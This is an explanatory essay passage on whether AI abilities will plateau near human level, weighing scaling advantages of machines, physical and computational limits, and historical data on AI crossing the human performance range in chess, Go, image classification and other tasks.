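Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects to the argument about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a few at a time and may never notice a pattern that involves them all. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on interactions between many parts of a molecule at once. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is an external tool that people used to solve the problem. Both descriptions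 are accurate, because Towell compares AlphaFold with people who don't have it, while Chollet lets people use the best tools available.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also quoted by Smith, suggest a different reason for a ceiling near human level. They believe trained people already predict some partly random outcomes, of which there are many, about as well as anyone could. They expect AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than such people. If an event happens 70% of the time and nothing shows in advance when it will, the best possible yes-or-no forecast is right 70% of the time. AI could then beat a person who is right 68% of the time by at most two percentage points.

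Humans must already perform nearly as well as possible on some tasks, but each case needs its own evidence. For example, people wrongly thought they played Go nearly as well as possible. Smith accepts that human reasoning may be close to a limit but still expects AI to have large effects, because machines can handle much more data and companies can build more machines.

### What machines can scale

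Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They base this partly on properties that grow with computing power in a machine but not in a brain.

| Property | In a machine | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More or faster chips can speed up both reading and reasoning | Neurons fire at about the same rates throughout life |
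| Working memory | A model can take in several books in seconds | People can think about only a few items at once |
| Copying | A copy includes everything the original has learned | Every child has to start learning from the beginning |
| Sharing experience | Copies can exchange full records, or even the adjustments that training makes to their numbers | People have to explain or demonstrate what they know |
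| Hardware | A program can move to a better computer | A person keeps the same brain |

Copying AI systems could change what AI can do even if no single system becomes smarter. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better chips and software cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They acknowledge that the trend may not last and that more advanced systems might need much more computing power.

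More workers don't always produce better work, however. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four strong young players. MIRI takes this as evidence that people combine their abilities badly because speech is slow. Machines could exchange information much faster, but a thousand copies of one model share its blind spots. If all of them misread a diagram, a vote won't correct the mistake. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether groups of AI systems can become superhuman together.

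Current models have mostly not used their advantage in sharing experience so far. They can pass on notes, but a copy gains little from a skill that the original never retained. They also still have trouble with very long inputs, so a model can hold several books in working memory without being able to reason well about all of them.

### Limits that bind people and machines alike

Faster computers help much less with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially with their size. A program that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices has to check 2^n combinations, so a machine a million times faster (about 2^20) can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Genewein and colleagues include such limits in their list but note that these limits often concern the worst case. A good method may find an excellent delivery route without checking every possible one, and a more intelligent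 system might find better methods.

Missing information also limits prediction, for machines as much as for people. Small errors in measuring the weather grow quickly, and if they doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a forecast by only about ten days (2^10 is 1,024). Reasoning can't replace information that nobody has collected, though a machine may be able to use more sensors.

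Experiments take time too. Suppose a research project needs six months of thinking and four months of waiting for cells to grow. If an AI did the thinking a thousand times faster, that part would take a little over four hours, but the project would still take four months, making it only 2.5 times as fast. MIRI guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, since many of their experiments run on computers. That would require about 98% of the work to speed up as much as their thinking. The share is surely much lower for drug trials.

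Genewein and colleagues also mention the speed of light, the energy needed to build things, and Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements can't be proved within a given system of rules. These limits mean that a superintelligence couldn't do everything, but we can infer very little from them about whether it could do a particular thing, such as cure aging. They are also all far from the human level. Signals in the brain, for example, travel at about a millionth of the speed of light.

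### How AI passed through the human range

If human ability were close to a general ceiling, AI progress should slow as it approaches the level of the best people. Chess has the longest record. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, a 1957 program played at about 800 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Computers took about 49 more years to pass Kasparov's peak rating of 2851. By July 2020, the best program was rated 3558.

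Computers gained about 42 points a year until they reached the best human level and about 50 points a year over the next 14 years. The ratings come from different pools of players, so the small increase in the rate means little, but progress shows no sign of slowing at the human maximum. Taken literally, a gap of 707 points means that Kasparov at his peak would score fewer than 2 points in 100 games.

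The time AI took to cross the human range varied widely across other tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports that computers took over 14 years to match an untrained person at classifying images, then three more to match a trained one. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, AI went from almost complete failure to a score probably above the average person's in about six months.

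These times are approximate. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that tried to collect more such times, found that developers tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed beginners or average players. Such lists also leave out tasks at which AI has not yet overtaken people, and any real plateau would be in one of those tasks.

Arle argued in 2025 that intelligence has an upper limit and took the flattening of benchmark scores as a sign of it. But a score out of 100 has to flatten as it approaches 100. In *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), Constantin first concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 99% looks ten times as large as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, yet each removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, progress from 2010 to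 2016 was roughly steady, apart from a jump in 2012.

Small differences in accuracy can matter a great deal in long tasks. A participant in the debate under *Why do people think intelligence will be easy?* points out that people recognize everyday objects with more than 99.9% accuracy and would struggle with long tasks if that fell to 99%. The chance of getting 100 such steps right in a row is about 90% at 99.9% accuracy (0.999^100) and about 37% at 99% accuracy (0.99^100).

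Test design also helps flatten the curve. A commenter on *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* notes that developers choose questions hard enough that models take a while to master them, so the curve would have much the same shape however fast AI was improving. Arle's ceiling could still exist, but saturated benchmarks can't be used to detect it, because the same models often do badly on the next, harder test.

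Chess and Go can mislead in the other direction. Their rules are fixed, a program can play millions of practice games, and the result of each game shows which side did better. This training doesn't require a human teacher, so it isn't limited to the human level. By contrast, a language model learning to write essays depends largely on human examples and human judges, who may not recognize an essay better than any they know. In the persuasion study, AI held to roughly human length and speed only equaled the coached debaters. That could reflect a limit in training, a limit on how far a few short messages can change anyone's mind, or neither.

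Progress differs greatly between tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the length of tasks AI could handle doubled about every 3 months in competition mathematics and every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving software. Over five years at those rates, task length would increase about a millionfold in mathematics and eightfold in self-driving. METR found no area where progress had stalled, but its data are now more than a year old, and in most areas they covered tasks at which AI was still well below the best people.

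Even if an AI's ability keeps rising, its practical value may not. Freedom to Tinker (2018) presents a simple model in which AI adds no value to a task until it overtakes people, after which its value rises quickly and then levels off near a maximum. Once a program reads X-rays perfectly, for example, it can't become more useful at that task. Its users might see no further improvement, even while its scores on a test of harder images kept rising.

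### Superhuman claims that physics leaves open

Physical limits allow a machine to outperform people at any task where the best human performance is below the best possible. They rule this out at tic-tac-toe, which an ordinary adult can already play perfectly, and would almost rule it out at forecasting elections if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. They also allow a machine to beat people by a wide margin on average across tasks, although the margin shrinks if the average gives most of its weight to tasks where little improvement on human performance is possible.

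A machine could also match people at every ability. The brain achieves human performance with 20 watts and about 1.4 kilograms of matter, and no known physical law limits that performance to living cells. But a machine couldn't be far better than people at everything, because people already do some tasks almost perfectly. This affects the strictest definitions of ASI. A system can't give a better answer than thousands of experts who have already found the best one, so on such tasks it could exceed them only in speed or cost.

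The learning claim is the hardest to judge on physical grounds. There is a limit to how much can be learned from a given amount of experience, and people could be close to it for some kinds of learning. If so, a machine with the same experience could match people at those kinds of learning but never far surpass them. It could still learn much more than people by collecting more experience and sharing it among its copies.
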